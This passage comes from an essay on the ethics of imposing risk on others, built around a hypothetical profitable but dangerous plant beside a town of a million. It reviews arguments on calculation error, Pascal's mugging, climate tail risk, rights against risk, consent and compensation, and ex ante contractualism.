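Some officials at CERN and Brookhaven discussed an "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk of extinction is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids, roughly 1 in a billion a year. The test uses the natural risk as a de minimis threshold. Kent replies that an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year could not excuse itself by pointing out how many people die of natural causes.

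### The chance that the calculation is wrong

Even a reassuring number is only as good as the reasoning behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that a safety report gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that the report's own argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is the argument's being sound, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

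Suppose the plant's engineers have calculated the risk at 1 in 100,000 a year, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that they have made a serious mistake and the true risk is 1 in 100. The possibility that they are right contributes almost exactly 1 in 100,000 to the overall risk. The possibility that they are wrong adds 1/1,000 × 1/100, or another 1 in 100,000. This doubles the risk and raises the expected harm to 20 deaths a year.

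At $10 million a life, the owners' $2 billion still outweighs that. But the expected loss exceeds $2 billion once the risk is above 1 in 5,000, and the risk would reach that level if the chance of a serious mistake were about 1 in 50. Ord and colleagues give some reason to think that mistakes are this common, at least in medicine. Studies of hospital drug charts suggest that 1 to 2 per cent of doses are wrong, even though patients' lives depend on them. Biomedical papers are formally retracted much less often, but one study estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 would be retracted if every journal were scrutinised as closely as the leading ones.

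Arithmetic is only one source of error. At the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954, American designers expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. The physicist Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old when nobody knew that radioactivity helps to keep it hot. Ord and colleagues therefore assess the theory, the model and the calculation separately. The strangelet argument by Dar and colleagues had about 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3 per cent chance of being flawed, far greater than the risk it was supposed to establish.

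The same problem affects even smaller probabilities. Physicists never published a probability that the Large Hadron Collider at CERN would create a dangerous black hole, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano, who co-wrote a safety study of the collider, spoke of less than 1 in 10^40. A court reviewing the experiment would have to ask how likely the reasoning behind that number was to be wrong.

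The hard part is estimating the danger if the reasoning is wrong, and Ord and colleagues admit that for the collider nobody has much idea. Their own example shows that an argument for safety can be flawed although its conclusion is true. Five years after the Brookhaven collider started up, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in the safety argument. The Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because nobody would be around to observe its destruction. When they corrected for this, they put the risk below 1 in a trillion a year, lower than the limit that Dar and colleagues had given. The engineers at the plant are probably in a worse position, since industrial accidents do happen and a badly designed plant could quite easily have a 1 in 100 chance of one.

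A mistake could equally have made a middling estimate too high or too low, but if a report puts the risk at 1 in a billion, the true figure could be much higher and hardly any lower. Ord and colleagues also apply their argument to themselves. If their method raises the report's estimate to 1 in a million, even someone who is 90 per cent sure that the method is wrong should put the risk at about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the original figure.

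Independent checks can reduce the problem. If a second team of engineers used different methods and also had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious mistake, the chance that both were wrong would be 1 in a million, and the extra risk would fall to 1 in 100 million. Real teams often share textbooks and data, so the improvement would be smaller. They may also share an employer. Ord and colleagues warn that people tend to reach the answer they want, and $2 billion a year for the plant's owners depends on a low estimate. One remedy they suggest is a "red team" that tries to show that the danger is real.

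### Vast harms at minute probabilities

This reasoning may seem to prove too much, because if no argument for safety is ever certain, someone can always describe a disaster so large that even a minute chance of it outweighs everything else. Philosophers call this problem *Pascal's mugging*. An unarmed stranger demands your wallet and says that otherwise he will use magic to kill 10^30 people. Even if you think there is only a 1 in 10^20 chance that he is telling the truth, the expected harm of refusing is 10 billion deaths, so it seems you should hand over the wallet, and if you hesitate he can name a larger number.

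The owners might accuse their critics of the same trick. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers a similar charge about artificial intelligence by saying that the claimed probabilities of disaster are very far from tiny. The residents can give much the same answer, since engineers deal with risks of 1 in 100,000 a year and the town really does have a million people. But this does not explain what to do about probabilities that are in fact minute.

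One suggestion is that most far-fetched dangers cancel out. Ord and colleagues consider whether dropping a pencil might destroy the world. Nobody knows of any way it could, so not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, and the two risks balance. Rendall (2017) makes a similar point in *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk* but notes that the balance may not be exact. Television broadcasts might attract aliens, who could destroy the Earth or save it from some other threat. If destruction seems even slightly more likely, the expected loss could still be large enough to justify switching off the transmitters. Rendall thinks the question of whether to do so is less absurd than it sounds.

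Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of how to weigh small probabilities against large rewards has some implausible implication. In their main example, God gives a dying man a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a 99.9 per cent chance of ten years, then for 100 years at 99.9 per cent of that probability, and so on. Each swap looks well worth taking, because it multiplies the reward by ten and barely lowers the probability. After 50,000 swaps, the man has less than a 1 in 10^21 chance of an unimaginably long life, and he dies almost at once.

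The same steps work for harms. The first prospect is one certain death, and each later prospect has ten times as many deaths but is 0.1 per cent less likely than the one before. Each step seems to make things worse. Anyone who accepts every step must say that a large enough catastrophe is worse than one certain death, even if the catastrophe is almost impossible.

One response is to accept this conclusion, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness, but that means giving the mugger what he asks for. They argue that a reckless theory also ranks any chance of an infinite reward, however small, above any finite reward that is certain. A person who becomes unsure whether recklessness is correct may still end up acting as the reckless theory recommends. If she weighs moral theories by how likely they are to be true, that theory's enormous stakes dominate her decision.

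The opposite response, timidity, is to hold that at some point a larger catastrophe no longer makes up for a slightly lower probability. The usual explanation is that badness has a limit. Suppose a coin toss gives somebody a pleasant day on tails and makes 10^10 people suffer for a year on heads. If that much suffering is already near the limit, a theory of this kind would tend to favour giving the same person a second pleasant day on tails, even if that meant making 10^80 people suffer on heads. A defender can set the limit higher, but then the same problem returns with bigger numbers. A limit also makes the importance of helping people here depend on how much suffering there is in distant galaxies, because that determines how close the universe already is to the limit. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, adds that if the value of an outcome is the sum of everyone's well-being,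 a limit of this kind can imply that we should choose prospects that are worse for some people and better for nobody.

People could also ignore the most extreme outcomes whenever their combined probability is below a threshold. This avoids the trick of splitting a death into seconds, but it makes the threshold matter far too much. The suffering of 10^80 people at a probability just below it would count for less than one person's bad hour at a probability just above it. The last option is to deny that if A is worse than B, and B is worse than C, then A must be worse than C. Each step in the series could then be worse than the one before without the last being worse than the first. But a regulator comparing several designs for the plant might then be unable to rank them at all.

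None of these solutions does much to excuse the owners. A threshold of 1 in 10^15 would dismiss the mugger, but the plant's risk would still count in full. Excusing the plant would require a threshold above 1 in 100,000, or a limit on badness so low that a million deaths would count as hardly worse than a few thousand.

### Weitzman and Nordhaus on climate catastrophe

Economists have had much the same argument over climate change. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) used 22 scientific studies to make a rough guess that, if governments tightened their policies only gradually, there was a 5 per cent chance of more than 10°C of warming within about two centuries and a 1 per cent chance of more than 20°C. He called these numbers "wildly uncertain", but his main argument does not depend on them. Nobody has experience of such a world,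 so the probabilities of the worst outcomes are themselves uncertain. This gives the distribution a *fat tail*, in which probabilities fall relatively slowly as outcomes get worse. Weitzman's "dismal theorem" states that under certain conditions the expected loss then has no limit, and the result of the calculation depends on the most extreme outcomes.

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replied that those conditions are very special. His simplified version uses Jones's utility functions with γ, the coefficient of risk aversion, above 1. Well-being then falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. If the probability density of very low consumption c is proportional to c^k, where a smaller k means a fatter tail, the expected loss is finite as long as

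k + 2 > γ.

When γ is 2, the loss is finite for every positive k, but when γ is 3, it is infinite if k is 1 or less. A fat tail is therefore not enough by itself to make the loss infinite, and a modest change in γ, which economists can only estimate, may turn a finite loss into an infinite one.

Nordhaus also thinks that the infinite loss is a fault in the utility function. The function implies that if $10 trillion would deflect an asteroid that might wipe out everyone's consumption, the world should pay even if the chance of a collision is 1 in 10^20 or far smaller. He would rather treat the catastrophe as extremely but not infinitely bad. Past collapses in consumption also did not seem to him to have tails fat enough for the theorem to apply. A later paper, *Testing the dismal theorem*, found more mixed evidence in estimates of the damage from carbon emissions. Two of three widely used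 climate-economy models did not support the theorem, the third supported it at low discount rates, and a wider set of published estimates gave it qualified support.

Weitzman, too, needed a finite figure to get usable answers, and proposed something like the value of a statistical life for civilisation as a whole. The answer then depends heavily on a number that nobody knows how to measure, but without a finite figure there may be no answer at all. Rendall points out that cutting emissions could also lead to disaster, perhaps through a depression that brings militarist governments to power and ends in nuclear war. If disasters are infinitely bad, cutting emissions and keeping them high both have an infinite expected loss, so we cannot use expected loss to choose between them. If the losses are finite, we can take into account that high emissions are much more likely to cause a disaster.

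Even when the possible loss is finite, there is a strong case for caution if experts disagree. Rendall adapts an example of Weitzman's about fire insurance that costs $200 a year and is worth $500,000 to the owner if her house burns down. One adviser puts the yearly chance of a fire at 1 in 10,000 and another at 1 in 1,000. She gives the first a 60 per cent chance of being right and the second 40 per cent. If she relied only on the first adviser, the insurance would be worth $50 a year to her and she would not buy it. If she takes both into account, it is worth about $230 and she should buy it. The same reasoning applies to residents who mostly, but not completely, trust the plant's engineers.

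Rendall would go further for risks to the whole of humanity and rule them out without calculating each time, provided it is well understood how the disaster could happen. His list of such risks includes climate change and nuclear war, and he thinks it is short for now. He accepts that new technology may lengthen it, and that the rule could then forbid a great deal.

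## Rights, consent and compensation

The calculations so far assume that a large enough gain could outweigh a resident's death. Many people would object that her life is her own, and that the owners may not trade it away however much they gain. A right not to be killed would clearly forbid the owners to kill her for $2 billion, but they only expose her to a 1 in 100,000 chance of death each year, which that right does not obviously rule out.

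### Nozick's options

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick asked how small the probability of a harm can be and still violate the rights of the person who faces it. McCarthy reports that Nozick called risk a "serious" problem for theories of natural rights. It is hard to set a level of expected harm above which an act violates a right, because stealing a penny violates a right and an ordinary drive through town can easily do more expected harm.

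A society could forbid a risky activity, allow it on condition that someone pays compensation, or allow it freely. Nozick distinguishes compensating only the people who suffer the harm from compensating everyone who faces the risk. The plant's owners will probably never pay anything if they owe money only to victims, but they must pay a million people every year if they owe it to everyone at risk.

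Nozick also asks why a society should forbid any act if the wrongdoer fully compensates the victim. His answer is that allowing some acts would make people afraid, even if they were sure of compensation. If anyone could break your arm provided he paid for it afterwards, you would live in fear of it. People who were never attacked would be afraid too, and no attacker would owe them anything. The residents' fear is easier to compensate, because it comes from a single plant whose owners could pay for it. Fear also can't be the only objection to the plant, because the owners could then remove the objection by keeping the danger secret.

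Compensation can also go to the people who are stopped from imposing a risk. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) explains how Nozick used risk to justify the state. People who enforce their own rights endanger and frighten their neighbours, so a dominant protection agency may stop them, but it must compensate them for the loss. Warren's *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State* (2026) argues that this justification fails at every step. Still, the plant's owners might use the idea to demand $2 billion a year for closing. Nozick would compensate an epileptic who is banned from driving, because driving is a normal and important part of life, but not someone who is banned from playing Russian roulette on strangers. Investors who can put their money into another business have lost much less than the epileptic.

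### A right against high risks only

Judith Jarvis Thomson's *Imposing Risks* (1985) gives the standard example of an innocent risk. A woman turns on her gas stove and, by a freak accident, causes her neighbour's death. Thomson held that the woman ought not to have caused his death, but that it was permissible for her to turn on the stove. This sounds contradictory, since she caused his death by turning on the stove. One way to resolve this is to distinguish what she ought to do given all the facts from what she ought to do given what she could know. Steigleder thinks only the latter can guide anyone's decision. If so, neither an accident nor forty years without one would prove whether the owners were right to open the plant.

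Thomson also discussed the idea that people have a right only against high risks. This would allow stoves and forbid Russian roulette, but Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, shows how someone could evade such a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1 in 500,000. A man puts one bullet into one of 100,000 six-shot revolvers, picks a revolver at random, spins the cylinder, aims at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger. The chance of death is 1 in 600,000, so on this view he has violated no right, yet it would still be permissible to stop him by force. The plant's yearly risk to each resident is higher, about the same as the risk from his shot if there were only 17,000 revolvers.

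At that threshold, the plant violates the rights of all million residents. But like the de minimis threshold, this one does not depend on how many people share a risk. In McCarthy's example, a man can dump a chemical in a pond, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of poisoning his one neighbour, or in a river, with a 1 in a million chance of poisoning each of a million people downstream. Dumping it in the river is much more likely to poison somebody, with a probability of about 63 per cent if the risks are independent, but only the risk from the pond may exceed the threshold.

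McCarthy therefore returns to the view that every risk, however small, infringes a right. To avoid forbidding almost everything, he allows good enough reasons to outweigh the right, as when someone who will otherwise die takes a drug from another person's stockpile without asking. On this view, dumping the chemical in the river infringes a million rights, while dumping it in the pond infringes only one. The plant also infringes a million rights, which seems to describe its owners' conduct more accurately. But making toast infringes the neighbours' rights too, because toasters occasionally start fires. If wanting a slice of toast can outweigh a right to life, even when the risk of death is tiny, the right seems weak, and $2 billion might outweigh a great many such rights.

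### Whether an accident would need explaining

Smith proposes that people have a right against harms that would be a normal result of someone's action, however improbable those harms are. He counts an outcome as abnormal if it would need a special explanation. If the man with the revolvers kills the stranger, the death needs no special explanation, since the bullet had to be in some chamber. If a toaster kills a neighbour, people will ask about the wiring, the gas supply and why no one raised the alarm. On his view, imposing the same chance of death can therefore violate a right in the first case but not in the second.

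On this account the plant's risk depends on how an accident would happen. Suppose the million deaths would require a cracked pipe, a failed alarm and a sleeping operator. Those failures would need explaining, so the owners may not be violating anyone's rights. But suppose the plant releases a poisonous gas that is harmless unless the wind, temperature and humidity all reach certain values together, which happens on average once in 100,000 years. If the gas then killed the town, there would be no failure to explain, so running the plant would be like playing Russian roulette with the residents.

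The distinction tracks something people care about, but it seems too generous to the first plant. Smith tentatively justifies it by saying that when a harm is abnormal, factors beyond a person's knowledge and control share the responsibility. But a plant's owners control its pipes, alarms and working hours, and their engineers have already worked out how often these will fail together. Smith leaves open whether to accept both a right against abnormally probable harm and a right against harm that would be normal. A careful owner would then have to keep the probability low and ensure that no accident could happen in the ordinary course of operation. Neither condition depends on how many people the accident would kill.

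### Steigleder's two classes of risk and Hansson's exchanges

Steigleder takes the size of the disaster into account. He gives people a right not to face risks without sufficient reason, and also a right, within limits, to do things that may endanger others. He therefore distinguishes two classes of risk. *F-risks*, or risks to freedom, are generally permissible, because banning them would restrict people too much. They include risks of slight or fully compensable harm, and risks of serious harm to a single person, provided the agent can control the risk. Driving imposes an F-risk on pedestrians only if the driver is careful. *W-risks*, or risks to well-being, are impermissible without a special justification. They include any risk that could harm a great many people at once, even if it appears to be under control.

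So the plant's excellent safety record would not be enough to justify the risk. Steigleder recognises three kinds of justification for a W-risk, and the owners in the original example have none of them. The residents have not agreed to the risk. It does not protect anyone's more important rights in an emergency, as breaking into a cabin might save a lost hiker. Nor is it part of a practice that protects the residents from worse dangers. A power station that keeps a cold city warm could meet this last condition, provided that society supports the victims if something goes wrong and those who gain most contribute most.

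He applies the same reasoning to banking. A town may need industry without needing this particular plant. Similarly, a modern economy needs financial markets, which inevitably put outsiders at some risk, but this does not justify every gamble a bank takes in them.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposes a simpler rule in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), based on the fair exchange of risks mentioned earlier. The exchange must benefit the person exposed, but it can cover different kinds of risk, so I may accept the risk from your factory because you accept the risk from my railway. Steigleder doubts that this explains why driving is acceptable, because pedestrians and cyclists do not endanger drivers to the same degree. He adds that if the exchange covers many different risks, it is hard to tell whether they balance.

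The residents get nothing from the plant, so it seems to fail Hansson's test. The owners could reply that the relevant system is the whole market economy. Thousands of firms impose small risks for profit, and the residents benefit because some of those firms make their food and medicine. This is a serious argument for letting firms take risks in general. It is less convincing for this plant, because the residents could have all those benefits under a rule that let firms take ordinary risks but not endanger whole towns. The owners would need to show that such a rule would leave the residents worse off.

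### Absolute prohibitions

Some philosophers hold that certain acts, such as killing an innocent person, are wrong no matter how much good they would do. If running the plant were such an act, no profit could justify it. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, asks what such a prohibition implies for acts that might kill but probably won't. Forbidding every act with any chance of killing brings back the problem of paralysis, while forbidding only acts that are certain to kill would rule out almost nothing, because hardly anything is certain. The remaining option is to forbid acts whose probability of killing exceeds some threshold.

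Suppose the threshold is a yearly risk of 1 in 50,000, and a firm wants to build two plants beside one town, each with a risk of 1 in 60,000. Each plant's risk is below the threshold, whether or not the firm builds the other, but together they create a risk of about 1 in 30,000, which no benefit can excuse. Huemer finds this paradoxical because, if it is right to build each plant regardless of the other, it should be right to build both.

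A natural response is to apply the threshold to the combined risk of everyone's actions. Huemer objects that even if courts convict only on very strong evidence, they will almost certainly punish someone innocent over millions of trials. An absolute ban on knowingly punishing the innocent would then rule out criminal courts, or make each jury's standard of proof depend on how many people other juries had convicted. That would be absurd for juries, but a similar rule may make sense for dangerous plants because a government has reason to limit their total risk.

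The threshold could instead apply to each person separately. Huemer imagines a soldier who can end a war in one of two ways. He can shoot one man, who has a 10.1 per cent chance of being an innocent civilian, or he can have a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroy it with a million civilians inside. Under a limit of 10 per cent per person, he must choose the second option, because each inhabitant of the ten cities faces a risk of exactly 10 per cent. Regulators who look only at each person's risk would make a milder version of this mistake with the hundred plants near different towns, which make a disaster more likely without adding to anyone's own risk.

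An absolutist might avoid these problems by forbidding only intended killing. That prohibition wouldn't apply to the plant, because its owners don't intend an accident, so somebody would still have to decide whether the side effect is acceptable.

Barrington's *Deontological decision theory* (2022) sets out what a successful repair would have to achieve, using examples in which a man called Gary has to choose a car to drive to work. The last column applies the same requirements to the plant.

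| What the theory must do | Gary's choice | The plant |
|---|---|---|
| Forbid high risks, whatever the benefit | He may not drive a car that is very likely to kill | No profit excuses a 1 in 10 chance of disaster |
| Allow some very low risks | He may drive a well-maintained car | A minute risk may be acceptable |
| Treat worse harms as worse | He should avoid a car whose crash would launch the world's nuclear weapons | Killing a town is worse than killing one caretaker |
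| Prefer lower risks among those it allows | He should take an equally good car that is safer | The owners should add a free safety device |
| Put higher duties before lower ones, and every duty before ordinary benefits | He should pay $1 more for a car that saves a life by removing carbon from the air | A life matters more than one more dollar of profit |

Four existing theories fail at least one of these tests. If killing is infinitely bad, for example, every risk of killing is infinitely bad too, and Gary can never drive. If he ignores small probabilities, he can drive, but he has no reason to prefer the safer of two fairly safe cars. Another theory puts a ceiling on how much good consequences can count, and Barrington adds a ceiling for saving lives as well. If Gary's trip to work will already save 5 million people, he is then so close to the ceiling for saving lives that he should choose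 an extra dollar over saving one more person.

Under Barrington's own theory, Gary adds up the expected violations of duty for each option, discards the options that are too bad, and picks the best of the rest. If a killing scores minus 10 million and the limit is minus 1,000, he may take up to a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing one person. An activity that exposes a single caretaker to a 1 in 100,000 risk of death scores minus 100 and passes. The plant, with ten expected killings a year, scores minus 100 million, and its owners would have to cut the risk to 1 in 10 billion for it to pass. These numbers are only illustrative, but the plant would fail even if the limit allowed a 1 in 10 chance of killing one person.

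The filter's weakness, like that of the de minimis threshold, is that its result depends on how people divide up the risk. Running the plant for a year fails, but running it for a single minute scores about minus 190 and passes. If the owners must count the whole year, so must a large bus company, which can expect to kill more than one pedestrian in that time. An absolutist who would allow the buses but not the plant has to explain the difference, which may be that the buses serve the people they endanger.

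Huemer prefers to give rights great but finite weight and to multiply that weight by the probability of violating them. If a life still counts as $10 million, the gain is again twenty times the expected loss. Someone who thinks it wrong to kill one person even to save twenty would reject that exchange. Many people hold that view about deliberate killing, though fewer would apply it to deaths that are an unintended side effect.

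### A veto for a million people

The owners could avoid these difficulties if the residents agreed to the risk. Steigleder accepts consent as a justification for W-risks, provided it is informed and voluntary. A patient who will die without a dangerous operation has little choice, but her surgeon may rely on her agreement because he did not create her predicament. An employer cannot rely in the same way on a poor man's agreement to do dangerous work that the employer could easily make safer. Residents who cannot afford to leave town are more like the worker than the patient, at least if the owners failed to take precautions they could afford.

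Hansson has pointed out a dilemma in extending informed consent from medicine to projects that affect many people. A patient can refuse an operation without stopping anyone else's, but a resident can't refuse the plant for herself alone. Requiring everyone to agree therefore gives each resident a veto and leads to the stalemate described earlier. One resident could hold out for a large share of the $2 billion. Even if each of the million residents independently had a 99.9999 per cent chance of agreeing, the chance that all of them would agree is only about 37 per cent. Some residents would also be children, who cannot give informed consent. But if the owners may go ahead over some people's objections, those people have not consented.

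A vote is the obvious substitute for every resident's consent. Suppose the owners of a dangerous plant offer every resident $500 a year, and 600,000 vote for the plant and 400,000 against. This is better than letting the owners decide, because the residents have to consider the danger and the owners have to offer something worth accepting. Democracies also routinely impose risks by majority decision, such as when they build roads or choose a vaccination policy.

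The 400,000 in the minority still have not consented. Most people think a majority may tax a minority to build a bridge, but may not sell a minority's lives to a company. A vote to accept the plant falls between these cases, because the majority accepts the same danger for itself. The result also depends on who may vote. In a national referendum, 50 million distant voters who want cheaper electricity could easily outvote a town of a million. A vote is a much stronger justification for the risk if only the people at risk take part, and if they share the danger and the money equally.

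The owners could improve on a simple vote by helping the losers to leave. Steigleder holds that people who bear more than their share of society's risks should generally have a chance to escape that position. If 50,000 residents wanted to leave and resettling each of them properly cost $100,000, the owners would pay $5 billion, or two and a half years' profit. People with elderly parents or local businesses might still feel forced to stay, but their staying would be much closer to consent than if the owners offered them nothing.

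### Paying the residents

Suppose the owners send every resident $100 a year, the value of her risk in EPA's example, without holding a vote. The payments total $100 million, or 5 per cent of the profit, and leave the owners with $1.9 billion. The owners could then say that the plant makes nobody worse off on average.

A payment based on the average is too small for some residents. One who would have demanded $500 to accept the risk is $400 short, and there may be many like her, especially among parents of young children. The payment also doesn't compensate anyone for fear. The owners could raise it to $500 for everyone, which would cost a quarter of the profit, but unless they asked the residents, they would still be guessing what each would accept.

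Nozick raises a different objection, about who gets the gain from the exchange. A house usually sells for more than the lowest price the seller would have accepted. A payment that only makes up for the residents' loss leaves the owners with the whole remaining gain of $1.9 billion. If the two sides had bargained and split that gain equally, each resident would have received $1,050 a year instead of $100, so the owners save $950 a year per resident by not asking for consent.

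Paying without asking sometimes seems acceptable. A hiker caught in a storm may break into an empty cabin and pay for the window later. Nozick considers allowing people to pay instead of seeking agreement when agreement would be too expensive to reach, provided the act is not one that people fear. The owners' best argument for paying without agreement is that negotiating with a million residents would be expensive. But people do fear such plants, and the owners know who their neighbours are and have years to talk to them. Payment without agreement makes the risk less unfair, but the owners still decide alone what other people's safety is worth. Contractualism, the theory that acts must be justifiable to every person they affect, addresses whether each resident could reasonably reject such an arrangement.

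Paying only after an accident is a much weaker defence. In Steigleder's example, a woman drinks coffee while reading a borrowed book. She may risk a spill if she can buy a new copy, but not if she has no money or the book is a signed first edition. Full compensation is possible for most property but almost never for serious injury. After an accident at the plant, there would be nobody left to compensate. Money could go to the victims' heirs, but many of them would have lived in the same town, and the firm's $5 billion comes to only $5,000 per death.

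Agreeing to a risk for money does not cancel every later claim. Steigleder thinks an employer who pays a worker to accept unavoidable danger must still arrange support for him and his family if he is hurt. The plant's owners would similarly owe something to residents' relatives in other towns, even if every resident had signed a contract.

### Whether acting for profit makes it worse

People often condemn a dangerous business by saying that its owners put profit before lives, but Smith's examples suggest that the motive itself doesn't make the act worse. If a man makes toast only because he hopes it might start a fire and kill his neighbour, his motive is vile, but it would be excessive to break down his door and smash the toaster. If someone whose toaster is broken agrees to play Russian roulette on a stranger in return for a slice of toast, with a very small chance of killing him, he does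 wrong because he takes such a risk for so little. He has no wish to endanger anyone, but his act is hardly better than if he did.

Lazar (2017), in *Risky Killing*, offers a way to measure this. Allie, a demolition worker, is about to blow up a building when she hears a voice inside. It might be a television, but she thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that someone is there. If she goes ahead for a commercial benefit B, she shows that she values not killing an innocent person, V, at no more than B divided by the probability:

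V ≤ B / p.

If Allie acts for profit when the probability of killing someone is 0.8, she values a life at no more than 1.25 times that profit, which is grossly disrespectful. If the probability is 0.01, she could value a life at up to 100 times the profit. Lazar concludes that if Allie does kill someone, the killing is a more serious wrong the more probable it was when she acted.

By this measure, the plant's owners value each life at no more than $200 million, since they accept ten expected deaths for $2 billion. That limit is far higher than the value regulators use, but the owners might still not care about the residents at all. The precautions they turn down are better evidence of their attitude. If they refuse to spend $30 million a year on the backup cooling system described earlier, which would prevent five expected deaths, they are treating a life as worth less than $6 million. An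 owner who runs the plant for profit but installs every worthwhile safety device treats the residents with more respect than a charity that runs the same plant carelessly.

The profit motive still affects which justifications are available. Steigleder holds that an emergency can justify a risk if someone's more important rights are at stake. The owner of a generator that keeps hospital patients alive can therefore appeal to those patients, whether or not he makes money from it. The plant's owners can appeal only to the $2 billion it earns them. Many rights theorists hold that rights rule out some justifications, so that one person's pleasure cannot excuse infringing another's right, however great the pleasure. If private profit is ruled out too, and if the plant does infringe the residents' rights, then the owners would have no better excuse if it earned $200 billion.

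## Justifying the risk to each person exposed

Even if rights don't settle whether the owners may run the plant, a resident can ask the owners to justify the risk to her in particular. Contractualism makes this demand the test of right and wrong. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon held that an act is wrong if every principle that would permit it could reasonably be rejected by somebody. The objector has to rely on what the principle would mean for her own life, so she cannot complain that it lowers total well-being or add her neighbours' complaints to hers.

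Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, illustrates contractualism with a choice between saving Ann from a terminal illness and sparing other people a mild headache. For a utilitarian, enough headaches would outweigh Ann's life. A contractualist compares Ann's claim with each headache sufferer's separately, finds hers stronger, and so saves her however many headaches there are.

The result depends on whether a resident's complaint is about dying or about a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying. If it is about dying, it is stronger than any owner's complaint, because a resident's life matters more to her than any dividend matters to an owner. But the plant will probably kill nobody, and a complaint about a small chance of dying is weaker and may not outweigh an owner's complaint about losing the dividend.

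### Before and after the outcome is known

*Ex ante justification* defends an act to each person by appeal to the risk and prospects she faces before the outcome is known. *Ex post justification* defends it by appeal to the harms and benefits people will end up with. Scanlon's book took the ex post view, which brings back the problem of paralysis. As Morgan-Knapp points out, even driving to a café might kill someone, and a pedestrian who would die that way could object that somebody else's coffee doesn't justify her death.

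Fried (2015) argues in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* that contractualists cannot escape this problem. In her view, many of their principles amount to adding up harms under another name, and the rest would rule out all action if people applied them to everyday risks.

In *Contractualism and social risk*, Frick (2015) defends the ex ante view as a solution. In his main example, as Rüger presents it, a virus will kill a million children unless they all receive one of three vaccines.

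| | What happens | Strongest complaint ex ante | Strongest complaint ex post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine 1 | Every child survives with one leg paralysed | A paralysed leg | A paralysed leg |
| Vaccine 2 | Each child has an independent 99.9 per cent chance of full health and a 0.1 per cent chance of death | A 1 in 1,000 chance of death | Death |
| Vaccine 3 | 999,000 children stay healthy, and 1,000 whom doctors can already name will die | Certain death | Death |

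Ex post, Vaccine 1 is best. Vaccine 2 will kill about 1,000 children, so someone will have a far stronger complaint than one about a paralysed leg. Ex ante, Vaccine 2 is best and Vaccine 3 is worst.

Frick argues for the ex ante ranking by first considering one child, Ann. Suppose full health is worth 10 to her, life with a paralysed leg 8, and death 0. Vaccine 1 would certainly leave her with a paralysed leg, so it is worth 8. Vaccine 2 gives her a 999 in 1,000 chance of full health and a 1 in 1,000 chance of death, so its expected value is 0.999 × 10 = 9.99. Anyone who cared only about Ann would choose Vaccine 2. To prefer Vaccine 1, her parents would have to treat a 1 in 1,000 chance of death as if it were more than 1 in 5. The other 999,999 children are in the same position, so Vaccine 2 is the best choice for each of them. If a child died, we could still tell her parents that we had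 done what was best for her on the evidence we had.

This argument is powerful, and Scanlon later acknowledged that the ex post view might have been a mistake. It also explains why Vaccines 2 and 3 seem so different, although about 1,000 children die in each case. With Vaccine 3 we know which children we are leaving to die, whereas with Vaccine 2 we know only that some will die.

### Victims who could be named

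Rüger doubts that knowing who the victims are should matter so much. He changes Vaccine 3 so that tests have found exactly 1,000 children for whom it will not work, but a computer failure has destroyed the records of who they are. Each child now has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being one of them, the same risk as with Vaccine 2. Frick would therefore have to permit a vaccine that he would forbid if someone restored the records. Rüger finds this arbitrary. Suppose we had picked this vaccine over an equally good one that would fail a different, unknown thousand children, and we recovered the records just before the injections. Switching vaccines would only favour one group of a thousand over another.

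In his other example, a villain holds 26 hostages in separate glass boxes and will kill them all unless you choose one of two options. He can shoot at Zeta's box, which is made of ordinary glass, and kill her. Or he can shoot at the other 25, whose thicker glass will stop the bullets but splinter and disfigure the people inside, leaving each with a life worth 9.5 out of 10. A contractualist has to spare Zeta, because nobody else's complaint is nearly as strong as hers.

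If the boxes are opaque, no one knows who is in the weak one. A shot at the weak box then gives each hostage a 1 in 26 chance of death and an expected value of about 9.62, compared with about 9.52 if the villain shoots at the other boxes. On Frick's view, you should now let the villain kill whoever is in the weak box. The killing is better for each hostage in expectation only if there are more than 20 thick boxes, so small injuries to enough people can outweigh a death. Rüger argues that the ex ante view brings back the adding-up that contractualists reject.

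Frick could accept this result. If the hostages in the opaque boxes cared only about their own prospects, all 26 would ask for the single shot, and it is hard to say which of them you would wrong by agreeing. The objection is stronger when someone could find out who the victims would be but prefers not to. Frick thinks we may go ahead without a test that would identify the doomed children if the test is very expensive, because no one has to spend unlimited amounts on information. A firm that could identify its victims cheaply would not have this excuse, but it would have an obvious motive not to run the test.

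The plant largely avoids the problem. An accident would kill the whole town, so no resident is secretly doomed while her neighbours are safe.

### When the people at risk do not share the gain

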